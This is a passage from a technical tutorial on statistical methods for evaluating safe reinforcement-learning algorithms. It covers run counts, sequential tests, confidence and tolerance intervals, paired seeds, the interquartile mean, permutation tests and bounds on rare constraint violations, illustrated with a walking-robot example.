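On the Reach and Push tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to have more similar scores than the next 17. A researcher who stopped at three could not have seen this from the interval. If scores followed a bell curve, three runs would give a narrower interval than 20 only about 3% of the time for one algorithm, and less often for an average over eight algorithms. More likely, a few runs ended very differently from the rest, and the first three included none of them.

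### Runs that occasionally fail

Patterson and colleagues give an example of such a distribution. They trained DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task, and about 5% of the runs performed very badly. The probability that ten runs include no such failure is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In their example, all ten runs did well, so the estimate of average performance was too high and the estimate of variation was too low. Four of the confidence intervals they calculated from those runs missed the true mean. They found rare, severe failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tested. In one, some of the learned policies jumped off a cliff immediately in every episode.

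A small share of failed runs can determine the safety result. Suppose 95% of an algorithm's runs produce a walking policy with a mean cost of 10, and 5% produce a sprinting policy with a mean cost of 600. The algorithm's true mean cost is 39.5, well above the budget, but most studies with ten runs would report about 10 because they would include no sprinting policy. A power analysis would not help if the pilot also had no failed runs, because the pilot would greatly underestimate $\sigma$, which is about 130.

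Patterson and colleagues found that on PuddleWorld, about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation and about 30 were enough to estimate the mean. Those numbers may be too low for discovering a rare failure. If a failure affects one run in 20, the chance of missing it is 36% with 20 runs and 21% with 30. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 59 runs. The same reasoning is used later to set an upper limit on the rate of violations when none have been observed.

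### Ranking many algorithms

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) used the most runs, in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated 1,000 smaller studies at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per combination, and checked whether each study would have reached the right conclusions.

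With 100 runs per combination and equal weight on every task, the confidence interval for an algorithm's overall score was still 0.15 wide on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. These bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs, were reliable only with about 100 runs or more. Jordan and colleagues conclude that identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds or thousands of runs per task.

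That is consistent with the 11 or 12 runs from the power analysis, because identifying the best algorithm is much harder. It requires separating the best from the runner-up, and the gap between them may be far smaller than any difference a designer would care about. Jordan and colleagues needed many more runs to compare the three best algorithms than to compare three whose performance differed widely. They also required that the confidence intervals not overlap, which takes about twice as many runs as testing the difference directly. Finally, they widened each interval to allow for 112 combinations of algorithm and task, which roughly triples the number of runs needed.

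The method of combining tasks also added uncertainty. One version calculated the task weights from the results, so that no algorithm could come first merely because the weights suited it. Noise in the results then affected the weights too, and the average interval at 100 runs widened from 0.15 to 0.18. With such weights, finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm was best on every task.

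The number of runs needed depends on the claim. About a dozen runs can support "this algorithm's mean cost on the walking task is at least 10 lower" if the runs vary only moderately and seldom fail. Supporting "this algorithm is the best of eight" may take more runs than is practical, and a study with ten runs should not make that claim unless the lead is very large.

### Adding runs until a rule is met

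Adding training runs and retesting until a result is significant raises the false positive rate. Researchers may do this because the right number of runs is hard to predict. For example, a researcher trains each algorithm five times, finds a promising difference that is not quite significant, then trains each five more times and tests again. If two algorithms are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, testing at the 5% level after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs produces a false positive about 14% of the time. More frequent checks raise the rate further. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) simulated a fair coin with a check after every toss, for up to 500 tosses. A method unsuited to repeated checks produced false positives in 22.5% of trials, compared with 4.2% for a valid method.

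Researchers who stop adding runs once the confidence interval looks narrow enough may stop too early if the first few runs agree by luck, as they did on two of the CRAX tasks. This stopping rule therefore needs a minimum number of runs.

AdaStop lets researchers add runs without raising the false-positive rate. With two algorithms, it works as follows:

1. Before training, choose the number of runs in a batch and the maximum number of batches, such as five runs per algorithm and six batches.
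2. Train one batch of each algorithm and calculate the difference between their total scores over all batches so far.
3. Swap scores between the algorithms at random within each batch, thousands of times, and recalculate the difference each time. This shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.
4. Stop and declare a difference if the real one exceeds a threshold based on the shuffled ones. The thresholds are strict enough that all the checks together have at most a 5% chance of a false positive. Otherwise, train the next batch.

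Mathieu and colleagues tested AdaStop on recorded results from two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on HalfCheetah. With batches of four and a maximum of 20 runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs per algorithm on average. Standard tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for 80% power. AdaStop saves more runs when the difference is obvious. It detected that SAC outperformed PPO on HalfCheetah after five runs, but on Hopper it used all 30 without finding a difference between them, which does not prove that they perform equally well there.

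AdaStop strictly limits the false-positive rate only when the two algorithms have identical score distributions. If they have the same mean but different distributions, the guarantee is approximate. In a simulated example where one algorithm occasionally scored far above its usual level, the false-positive rate reached 20%. Algorithms with rare, very unsafe runs have similarly lopsided distributions, so this weakness matters for safety. Mathieu and colleagues recommend setting the maximum number of runs to at least 30, and they warn that very small batches can give wrong results.

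Newer methods let researchers check the results after every trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that resembles a series of bets that a new policy is better than an old one. The stake starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it is multiplied by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is a bet size between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore stop as soon as the stake reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. The method used up to 70% fewer trials than tests that fix the number of trials in advance. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to ranking several policies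 and concentrates trials on the pairs that are hardest to distinguish.

Both papers compare finished policies, so their trials are test episodes. To compare algorithms, each trial would have to be a separate training run, and the 0-to-1 scale can then require many runs. The walking robot's cost can range from 0 to 1,000, so a difference of 10 is only 0.01 on that scale. Even if every pair of runs showed that difference, the stake would take 302 pairs to reach 20. Capping the cost at 100 would reduce this to 32 pairs but would also hide how high the cost was in the worst runs. For a modest number of training runs, checking in batches is more practical.

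With six batches of five runs, AdaStop would need at most 30 runs of each walking algorithm, or 12.5 hours per algorithm at 25 minutes per run. The comparison can stop after ten runs if the difference in mean cost is clear by then, but ten runs would probably not include a failure that affects one run in 20. A study that also makes a claim about such failures should fix a separate minimum number of runs, such as 59, and complete them all even if the comparison ends earlier.

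## Confidence intervals and tests for comparing methods

Suppose ten training runs of the walking algorithm, each tested in 1,000 episodes, give ten mean costs that average 21, with a standard deviation of 6. The average is within the budget of 25, but ten new runs would give a different average, and some of the ten policies probably exceed the budget. A confidence interval shows how far the average could be from the algorithm's true mean, and a tolerance interval shows how much individual policies vary.

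### Three kinds of interval

Let $\bar{x}$ be the average of the $n$ run means and $s$ their standard deviation. The t interval for the algorithm's true mean cost is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ is larger for studies with few runs because $s$ is itself an estimate. For 95% confidence it is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.26 with ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. The walking algorithm's interval is 16.7 to 25.3. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean.

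Some studies, including *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), calculate 95% confidence intervals as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, regardless of the number of runs. If the run means are normally distributed, such an interval contains the true mean only 88% of the time with five runs and 81% with three.

To compute a bootstrap interval, a program draws $n$ runs at random, with replacement, from the $n$ observed runs and averages their results. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. This method does not assume a bell curve, and it also works for a median or any other summary.

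With few runs, however, the bootstrap interval is too narrow. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) measured the false-positive rates of several tests on algorithms with equal means. They advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm. For bell-shaped scores, a rough calculation gives the bootstrap a false-positive rate of 12% with five runs and 8% with ten, instead of 5%. Patterson and colleagues still recommend the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons, because skewed results can make the t interval misleading. For the mean of ten or so runs, the t interval is the better choice unless a plot shows a few runs far from the rest. In that case neither interval is reliable, and the study needs more runs.

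A tolerance interval covers a stated share of individual runs. Because only high costs matter here, an upper bound is enough:

$$\bar{x} + k\,s .$$

With ten bell-shaped results, $k = 2.36$ gives 95% confidence that at least 90% of runs fall below the bound.

| Interval | What it covers | Ten walking runs | With unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| t interval | The mean over all possible runs | 16.7 to 25.3 | Shrinks to 21 |
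| Bootstrap interval | The mean over all possible runs | About 17.5 to 24.5 | Shrinks to 21 |
| Upper tolerance bound | 90% of individual runs | 35.1 | Falls to 28.7 |

The last column assumes a true mean of 21 and a true standard deviation of 6. About a quarter of the policies would then have a mean cost above 25, however precisely the study measured the average. An engineer who will install one policy therefore needs the tolerance bound or a test of that policy. The highest cost among 29 runs is a valid bound for the same 90% of runs even if the costs don't follow a bell curve.

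If each run either passes or fails, researchers can calculate an interval for the share of new runs that would pass. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. When all 50 of its runs reached a milestone, the interval was 92.9% to 100%. For ten successes in ten runs, the same formula gives 72% to 100%.

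### The run as the unit of analysis

The walking study has 10,000 test episodes but only ten observations of the algorithm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term *pseudoreplication* for treating dependent observations as independent. The remedy is to find the level at which the experiment redraws its random conditions, usually the seed in a simulation study, and reduce the data to one number per unit at that level.

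Pooling the episodes instead makes the confidence interval much too narrow. In the previous section's example, the standard deviation was 8 between runs and 20 between episodes of one run. If researchers treat the 10,000 episodes as independent, the 95% interval for mean cost is the average plus or minus 0.4. The correct interval, calculated from the ten run means, is plus or minus 5.7. The pooled interval contains the true mean only about 13% of the time, and a test on pooled episodes would find a "significant" difference between two equally good algorithms 87% of the time.

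*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* avoids this mistake by resampling whole runs. Its reward bonus reduced the catastrophe rate on the hardest driving setting by 12.2 percentage points, with an interval of 3.2 to 21.8. Treating the 1,000 test episodes as independent would have given an interval of about 6.8 to 17.6. The paper's replication supports the wider interval. On this setting, the catastrophe rates of two sets of runs with the same bonus differed by 8.2 points, a gap that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if episodes were independent.

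The episode is the right unit of analysis when the claim is about one finished policy. Checkpoints within a run never substitute for separate runs, and *What Broke & Why* warns against using the fluctuation between checkpoints as the standard deviation when planning the number of seeds.

### When runs can be paired

Researchers can train two methods from the same ten seeds, subtract the results seed by seed, and calculate a t interval from the ten differences. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analyses when this helps. If both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, and their results have a correlation of $\rho$ across seeds, the variance of the average difference is

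$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{D}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to a tenth of its unpaired value. A correlation of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a negative correlation increases it.

Sharma tested pairing runs by seed on a simulated economy in which a government learns tax policy with or without a basic income. Over 22 seeds, correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one set of runs, the basic income reduced a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The paired interval for the reduction was 0.027 to 0.052, while the unpaired interval was −0.018 to 0.097, which includes zero. Sharma suggests that for a given seed, both versions settled into much the same fiscal regime. That is plausible for two variants of one system, but different algorithms may have much less in common. Colas and colleagues treat runs of different algorithms as unpaired.

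Giving two programs the same seed does not pair their runs if the programs use their random numbers differently. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, two neural networks of different sizes draw their starting weights from the same generator as the environment. The larger network draws more numbers, so the environment then picks a different starting state, even though both runs use seed 0. Separate generators for the network and the environment solve this problem. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* documents how each of its variants derives its random numbers from the shared seed, so readers can judge what the variants have in common.

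Even with separate generators, pairing may help little for the walking robot. Two runs can begin in the same pose, but their policies soon act differently and learn from different data. Pairing helps more when the seed fixes something with a lasting effect, such as the hazard layout, the floor friction or a pretrained policy that both methods start from.

Sharing seeds is a sensible default because pairing does little harm even when the paired results are uncorrelated. With ten runs, the paired interval is then about 8% wider than the unpaired one, since its multiplier is 2.26 instead of 2.10. Researchers should choose the paired analysis before they see the results, because picking the narrower interval afterwards raises the false-positive rate. They should also report the correlation. When bootstrapping, they should resample the differences to keep each pair together, as the textbook *Deep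 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends.

For unpaired runs, Welch's interval allows the two methods to have different standard deviations:

$$\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2 \pm t_{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}} .$$

Statistical software calculates $\nu$, which determines the multiplier. Colas and colleagues found the corresponding test more robust than the alternatives, but its false-positive rate reached about 10% when one algorithm's scores were skewed, even with many runs. They therefore suggest a 1% significance threshold in doubtful cases. This advice applies to many safety comparisons because costs are often skewed.

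### Testing "within budget and not much worse in return"

Studies of safe reinforcement learning often claim that a new method stays within the budget and loses little return compared with a baseline. A test that finds no significant difference in return does not support the second part of that claim. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, the study may just have had too little computing power to detect one. The following test requires positive evidence for both parts:

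1. Before training, fix the budget $d$ and a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss of return that would be acceptable.
2. Calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound on mean cost, $U = \bar{C} + t\,s_C/\sqrt{n}$.
3. Calculate the difference in return for each pair of runs, new method minus baseline, and a one-sided 95% lower bound on the mean difference, $L = \bar{D} - t\,s_D/\sqrt{n}$.
4. Make the claim only if $U < d$ and $L > -\Delta$.

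A one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on the side that matters, so its multiplier is smaller: 1.83 with ten runs and 2.13 with five. For the walking algorithm, with a mean cost of 21 and a standard deviation of 6, the upper bounds are

$$21 + 1.83 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 24.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 21 + 2.13 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 26.7 .$$

The algorithm passes with ten runs and fails with five, although the average and the spread are the same. The failure means that five runs give too little evidence that the algorithm is safe, not that it is unsafe.

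Suppose the margin for the return is 150 points, which is equivalent to walking 0.15 metres per second more slowly over a full episode. If the new method earns 40 points less on average and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 150, the lower bound with ten runs is −127, so the method passes. Without pairing, and with a standard deviation of 200 for each method, the bound would be −195 and the method would fail.

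This procedure makes two tests at the 5% level, but it needs no correction because the method must pass both. The joint claim is false only if at least one of its parts is false. Suppose the true mean cost is above 25. The method then has at most a 5% chance of passing the cost test, and requiring it to pass the return test as well cannot raise that chance. The same argument applies if the loss of return is too large. A correction would be needed if passing either test were enough, because the method would then have two chances to succeed by luck.

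Requiring a method to pass both tests lowers power. If a good method has an 80% chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it passes both only 64% of the time. Each test needs about 90% power for the pair to reach 80%. With a true mean cost of 21 and a standard deviation of 6, the cost test needs about 21 runs to reach 90% power, and ten runs give it only about 60%.

Fixing a margin in advance is useful only if the test requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above that margin. Reveron-Fonseca, who studied whether memory helps an agent search a grid, set a margin of 15 percentage points before training, but required only that the average difference reach 15 points and that the interval exclude zero. A difference of 16 points with an interval of 1 to 31 would have met both conditions, although the true difference could be far below 15.

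The joint test concerns the average run, so it is weaker than a rule that every run must have a mean cost of at most 25. An algorithm with a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of 6 across runs would satisfy that rule in only about 5% of studies with ten runs. Researchers should decide before training whether to make a claim about the average run or about every run.

### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended it for studies that run each algorithm three to ten times on many tasks. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games, then drew smaller samples from those runs to imitate typical studies. The usual summary, the median across games, was still very uncertain with 50 runs.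 The IQM had much narrower confidence intervals and needed far fewer runs to detect a given improvement.

Their *stratified bootstrap* works as follows:

1. Rescale the scores on each task so that tasks are comparable, for example with 0 for random play and 1 for an average human player.
2. Within each task, draw as many runs as the study had, at random with replacement.
3. Combine the draws from all the tasks and calculate the IQM.
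4. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

When checked against a much larger set of runs, the bootstrap intervals were accurate with ten runs per task but too narrow with three. The advice to avoid the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs applies to single tasks, whereas ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores. Because the procedure always keeps the same tasks, the intervals show how much results might vary across new runs on those tasks, not how the methods would perform on new tasks.

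For safety results on a single task, the IQM can hide unsafe policies. Suppose eight walking policies each have a mean cost of 10 and two each have a mean cost of 120. The average is 32, well above the budget, but the IQM is 10 because it drops both unsafe policies. A table that lists only the IQM would miss the problem, which the IQM's bootstrap interval of 10 to 65 would reveal.

Recent studies show the same effect for return. In *SUN* (2026), one version of the paper's exploration method ranked second by IQM but fifth by median, because it collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. *R2R2* (2026) reports a larger advantage over its baselines in the mean than in the IQM, and attributes the difference to catastrophic runs that its method prevents. A method designed to prevent rare unsafe runs would similarly show little advantage in the IQM of cost.

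The argument for the IQM is that extreme scores in a large suite often reflect the task more than the algorithm. In the game James Bond, two of the algorithms Agarwal and colleagues examined scored more than 50 times the human level, enough to dominate an average over 55 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the IQM because a few Atari runs with unusually high scores can inflate the mean. Patterson and colleagues corresponded with the IQM's inventors and report that the inventors intended it for collections of environments.

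This is a good reason to use the IQM for return across many tasks, but not for cost. If a method exceeds the budget in every run on one task out of eight and has low costs on the others, the failures make up 12.5% of the results, and the IQM drops them all.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which scores fall short of a target. Reversing it for cost gives the average excess over the budget:

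$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(x_i - d,\; 0).$$

The average excess over the budget is 19 for the ten walking policies, because the two unsafe ones exceed it by 95 each and the other eight count as zero. Unlike in the mean cost, safe runs can't offset unsafe ones.

### Intervals for the worst episodes

For a single policy with $m$ test episodes and a worst fraction $\alpha$, the standard error of the CVaR is approximately

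$$\sqrt{\frac{s_\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - q)^2}{\alpha\, m}},$$

where $q$ is the lowest cost among the worst episodes and $s_\alpha$ is the standard deviation of their costs. Suppose the worst 100 of 1,000 episodes have costs from 14 upwards, with an average of 24 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error is 1.4 and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 26.3, so the study cannot claim that the CVaR is within the budget of 25. With 100 episodes and the same values, the bound would be about 31. Bootstrapping the episodes is an alternative, but it can't reproduce severe episodes that the test never encountered, and the next section deals with violations that rare.

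For a claim about the algorithm, researchers can calculate the CVaR of each run and use a t interval for the average of those values. A CVaR calculated from all the episodes pooled together describes the risk to somebody who installs a policy from a randomly chosen run. Suppose nine policies have a cost of 10 in every episode and one has a cost of 120 in every episode. The average of the ten CVaRs is 21, which is within the budget, but the pooled CVaR, the average cost of the worst 10% of all the episodes, is 120. A study that reports the pooled CVaR should still bootstrap whole runs, because all the bad episodes in this example come from one run.

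### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance alone could produce. For paired runs, if the methods are equivalent, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. A *sign-flip test* therefore calculates the average difference for every possible combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For unpaired runs, a permutation test shuffles the method labels instead, as AdaStop does. Adding the margin $\Delta$ to each paired difference turns a one-sided sign-flip test into a test of "not much worse".

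The number of possible rearrangements limits how small the p-value can be. The table shows the smallest possible two-sided values.

| Runs per method | Paired, flipping signs | Unpaired, shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

With five paired runs, a two-sided permutation test can never reach the usual 5% level, even if the new method wins every time. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* found that the reward bonus raised the catastrophe rate in its easiest driving setting, with three runs per method. The bootstrap interval for the increase, 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points, excludes zero, but a two-sided permutation test on these runs could not give a p-value below 0.10, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the interval suggests.

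When the difference between methods is large, ten runs are enough to detect it. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained robots with a separate recovery controller that takes over before a fall. On the four-legged Ant, this method reached a success threshold in all ten runs, while each of five baselines reached it in none. Shuffling the method labels gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for each comparison.

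Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs, because their version gave too many false positives with very few runs. The cause may be how it counted ties. With two runs per method, a correct p-value cannot be below 0.33, yet their test declared a small true difference significant 30% of the time. Counting the observed arrangement and every tie as "at least as extreme" avoids this problem. The test still has a weakness when the distributions differ in shape, as does AdaStop.

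The Mann–Whitney test, a common choice for skewed data, ranks all the runs and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) uses it because some of its runs crash early. In safety comparisons, the test can favour the wrong method. For example, the ten walking policies have costs near 10 or 120, with a mean of 32. If ten policies from another algorithm all had costs of about 20, the first algorithm would have the lower cost in 80% of the possible pairings, so the test would favour it ($p \approx 0.02$) despite its higher mean cost.

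### Many tasks and many methods

A study that compares a new method with four baselines on eight tasks makes 32 comparisons. If none of the differences is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.16% here. Keeping 80% power then takes about twice as many runs as testing at 5%.

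Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never detects fewer differences. It sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With p-values of 0.010, 0.020 and 0.040, only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni, whose threshold is 0.017. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

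Whether a study needs a correction depends on how it combines the tests. A claim that a method is within budget on every task requires every test to pass, so it needs no correction, for the same reason as the joint test. A claim that a method is better than the baseline on at least one task does need a correction, as does a table that stars each significant result. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* corrects for its five methods within each task but not across tasks, which is enough for a claim about one task chosen in advance.

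Correcting for multiple comparisons can also increase the number of runs needed. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) compares methods over seven shared seeds with a sign-flip test and reports uncorrected p-values. On one measure, its method scored below learning from scratch with a p-value of 0.016, the smallest possible with seven pairs. A Bonferroni correction for four comparisons raises even that value to 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

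The simplest remedy for multiple testing is to make fewer claims. For the walking robot, the main claim could rest on one joint test against one tuned Lagrangian baseline, with all other comparisons labelled exploratory. Reveron-Fonseca treated comparisons added partway through the study as exploratory, reporting them without a correction or a verdict. The correction for the main comparisons still counted three tests, although one of the planned experiments never took place.

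### Effect sizes

A p-value does not measure how large a difference is. With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes significant, which is one reason Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests. The p-value is also not the probability that a finding is wrong. Patterson and colleagues cite simulations in which up to 26% of findings with a p-value of 0.05 were false.

The *relative effect size* is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation between runs. Colas and colleagues found a value of 0.93 between SAC and TD3 on the HalfCheetah robot, using 192 runs of each. This measure is useful for planning how many runs to do, but it is a poor guide to harm. If two walking algorithms have mean costs of 10 and 12 and a standard deviation of 1, the relative effect size is 2, which counts as large, but the actual difference is two steps per episode, or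 0.016 seconds of speeding.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest the *probability of improvement*, the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another, averaged over tasks. It is easy to understand but does not account for the size of each win, so it has the same weakness as the Mann–Whitney test when a few runs are very unsafe.

For safety results, the most informative effect size is usually a difference in the original units, such as seconds of speeding per minute or falls per training run, reported with its confidence interval. Ratios can help when counts differ greatly, as when Daneshmand and colleagues report 255, 43 and 21 times fewer training falls than ordinary PPO on three simulated robots. But each fall can damage a physical robot, so anyone planning to train on hardware also needs to know how many falls remain.

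## Estimating the probability of rare violations

Suppose the walking-robot study trains ten policies, tests each in 1,000 new episodes, and finds no episode with a cost above the budget of 25. The observed violation rate is zero, and both ends of the bootstrap interval are zero too, because resampling 10,000 zeros produces only zeros. But the true rate could be one in a million, or even one in 5,000. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with the result.

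### What zero violations rule out

If each episode breaks the limit with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no violation in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a study records no violations in $n$ independent episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation probability $p$ is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. At any higher probability, more than 95% of such studies would record at least one violation. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. With 1,000 episodes, the exact bound is 0.2991% and the approximation is 0.3%. With ten episodes, the exact bound is 26% and the approximation is 30%, so small samples need the exact formula, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$.

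The upper bound on the probability of a violation rises quickly once violations appear. For a policy tested in 1,000 episodes, it is 0.47% after one violation and 0.63% after two. Researchers who respond to a violation by retraining have a new policy, which needs a new test. If they keep retraining until a policy passes, the bound no longer holds, because choosing a policy by its test result makes it look safer than it is, as happens when researchers pick the best of 20 checkpoints.

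### Bounds for the policies and for the algorithm

The ten runs of the walking study support three different bounds:

| Claim | Observations without a violation | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Average violation rate of these ten policies | 10,000 episodes | 0.03% |
| Violation rate of one of these policies | 1,000 episodes | 0.3% |
| Share of future runs that yield an unsafe policy | 10 runs | 26% |

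The pooled bound of 0.03% applies only to the average rate of the ten policies, and it holds even if their rates differ. One policy could have a rate of 0.3% and the other nine a rate of zero. An engineer who picks one policy to install should therefore use 0.3% as the bound for that policy.

Both episode bounds assume that the policies stay fixed, that the episodes were not used in choosing them, and that each episode draws its conditions independently from the distribution the claim is about. Repeating 50 starting states 20 times each does not give 1,000 independent episodes.

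The 26% bound assumes that the runs are independent, that future runs use the same algorithm and settings, and that the test detects unsafe policies. A policy that breaks the limit in 1% of episodes will almost never complete 1,000 episodes without a violation, but one that breaks it in 0.1% of episodes has a 37% chance of doing so. "Unsafe" in this claim should therefore mean a violation rate of about 1% or more.

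The 26% bound can fall only with more runs, not with longer tests of the same ten policies. A 5% bound requires 59 runs without an unsafe policy, and a 1% bound requires 299.

### How many plain episodes a rare event needs

The table shows how many plain random episodes one policy needs. The times assume 1,000 steps per episode and 340,000 steps per second, the peak simulation speed for the humanoid walking task in CRAX.

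| Violation rate | Violation-free episodes to show that the rate is lower | Episodes to estimate it with a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (9 seconds) | 100,000 (5 minutes) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (15 minutes) | 10 million (8 hours) |
| 1 in a million | 3 million (2.4 hours) | 100 million (3.4 days) |

With a simulator this fast, plain testing is practical even for a target of one in a million, and it is the most trustworthy method because it doesn't require guessing how violations happen. With a simulator 100 times slower, the times in the last row become ten days and 340 days.

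A policy's true violation rate must be well below the target for the policy to pass reliably. Over 3 million episodes, a policy with a true violation rate of one in two million has only a 22% chance of showing no violation. At a rate of one in ten million, the chance is 74%.

When plain testing is too slow, importance sampling and multilevel splitting can estimate the probability of a violation from fewer episodes. Adversarial search finds failures but does not estimate how often they occur. *Algorithms for Validation*, a 2026 textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers both finding failures and estimating their probability.

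### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers make dangerous conditions more common in the test than in operation, then correct for this when they calculate the rate. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of conditions $x$ in operation and $q(x)$ their probability in the test, known as the *proposal*. Each episode gets a weight $W_i$, and the estimated violation rate is the weighted share of violations:

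$$W_i = \frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i > d].$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated tests, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every condition that can lead to a violation.

For example, suppose the walking robot gets a hard push in one episode out of 1,000. It exceeds the budget in 10% of the episodes with a hard push and in none of the others, so its true violation rate is one in 10,000. An importance-sampled test could work as follows:

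1. Give the robot a hard push in half of the test episodes.
2. Give these episodes a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$ and the others a weight of $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$.
3. Run 1,000 episodes. About 500 include a hard push, and about 50 of those exceed the budget.
4. Calculate the estimate: $50 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000 = 0.0001$, or one in 10,000.

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Plain testing would need about 526,000 episodes for the same precision.

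If disturbances occur at every step, the weight is a product of one ratio per step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) shows that the probabilities of the system's own motion and actions cancel out of the weight. Researchers therefore need to know the distribution of the disturbances but not the system's equations.

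Choosing the proposal is difficult. The ideal one would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in operation, but constructing it would require already knowing all the failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early study of the problem for learned policies, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which starting conditions are dangerous. They used data from weaker policies from earlier in training, which fail more often and so give the network more failures to learn from. The test then samples conditions with a high predicted risk more often.

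Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling. The typical final policy fell once in 110,000 episodes, so for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, plain testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes, more than training took. They counted how many episodes each method needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Importance sampling needed 15,000 and plain testing 510,000. On a driving task, the two methods needed 750 and 11,000. This use of importance sampling depends on the final policy failing in similar ways to the weaker policies.

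### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score $S$ that shows how close an episode came to a violation. For the walking robot, the score can be the speed at the 26th-fastest step of the episode, because the cost exceeds 25 exactly when that speed is above the limit of 2.34 metres per second. For rising levels $s_1 < s_2 < \dots < s_K = 2.34$, with $s_0$ below every possible score,

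$$P(S > s_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(S > s_k \mid S > s_{k-1}).$$

The procedure is:

1. Simulate 1,000 episodes and find the score that 10% of them exceed, say 2.31.
2. Keep those 100 episodes and copy them until there are 1,000 again.
3. Redraw some of the random disturbances in each copy and simulate it again. Keep the new version if its score is still above 2.31, and otherwise keep the old one. Repeat this until the copies differ from one another.
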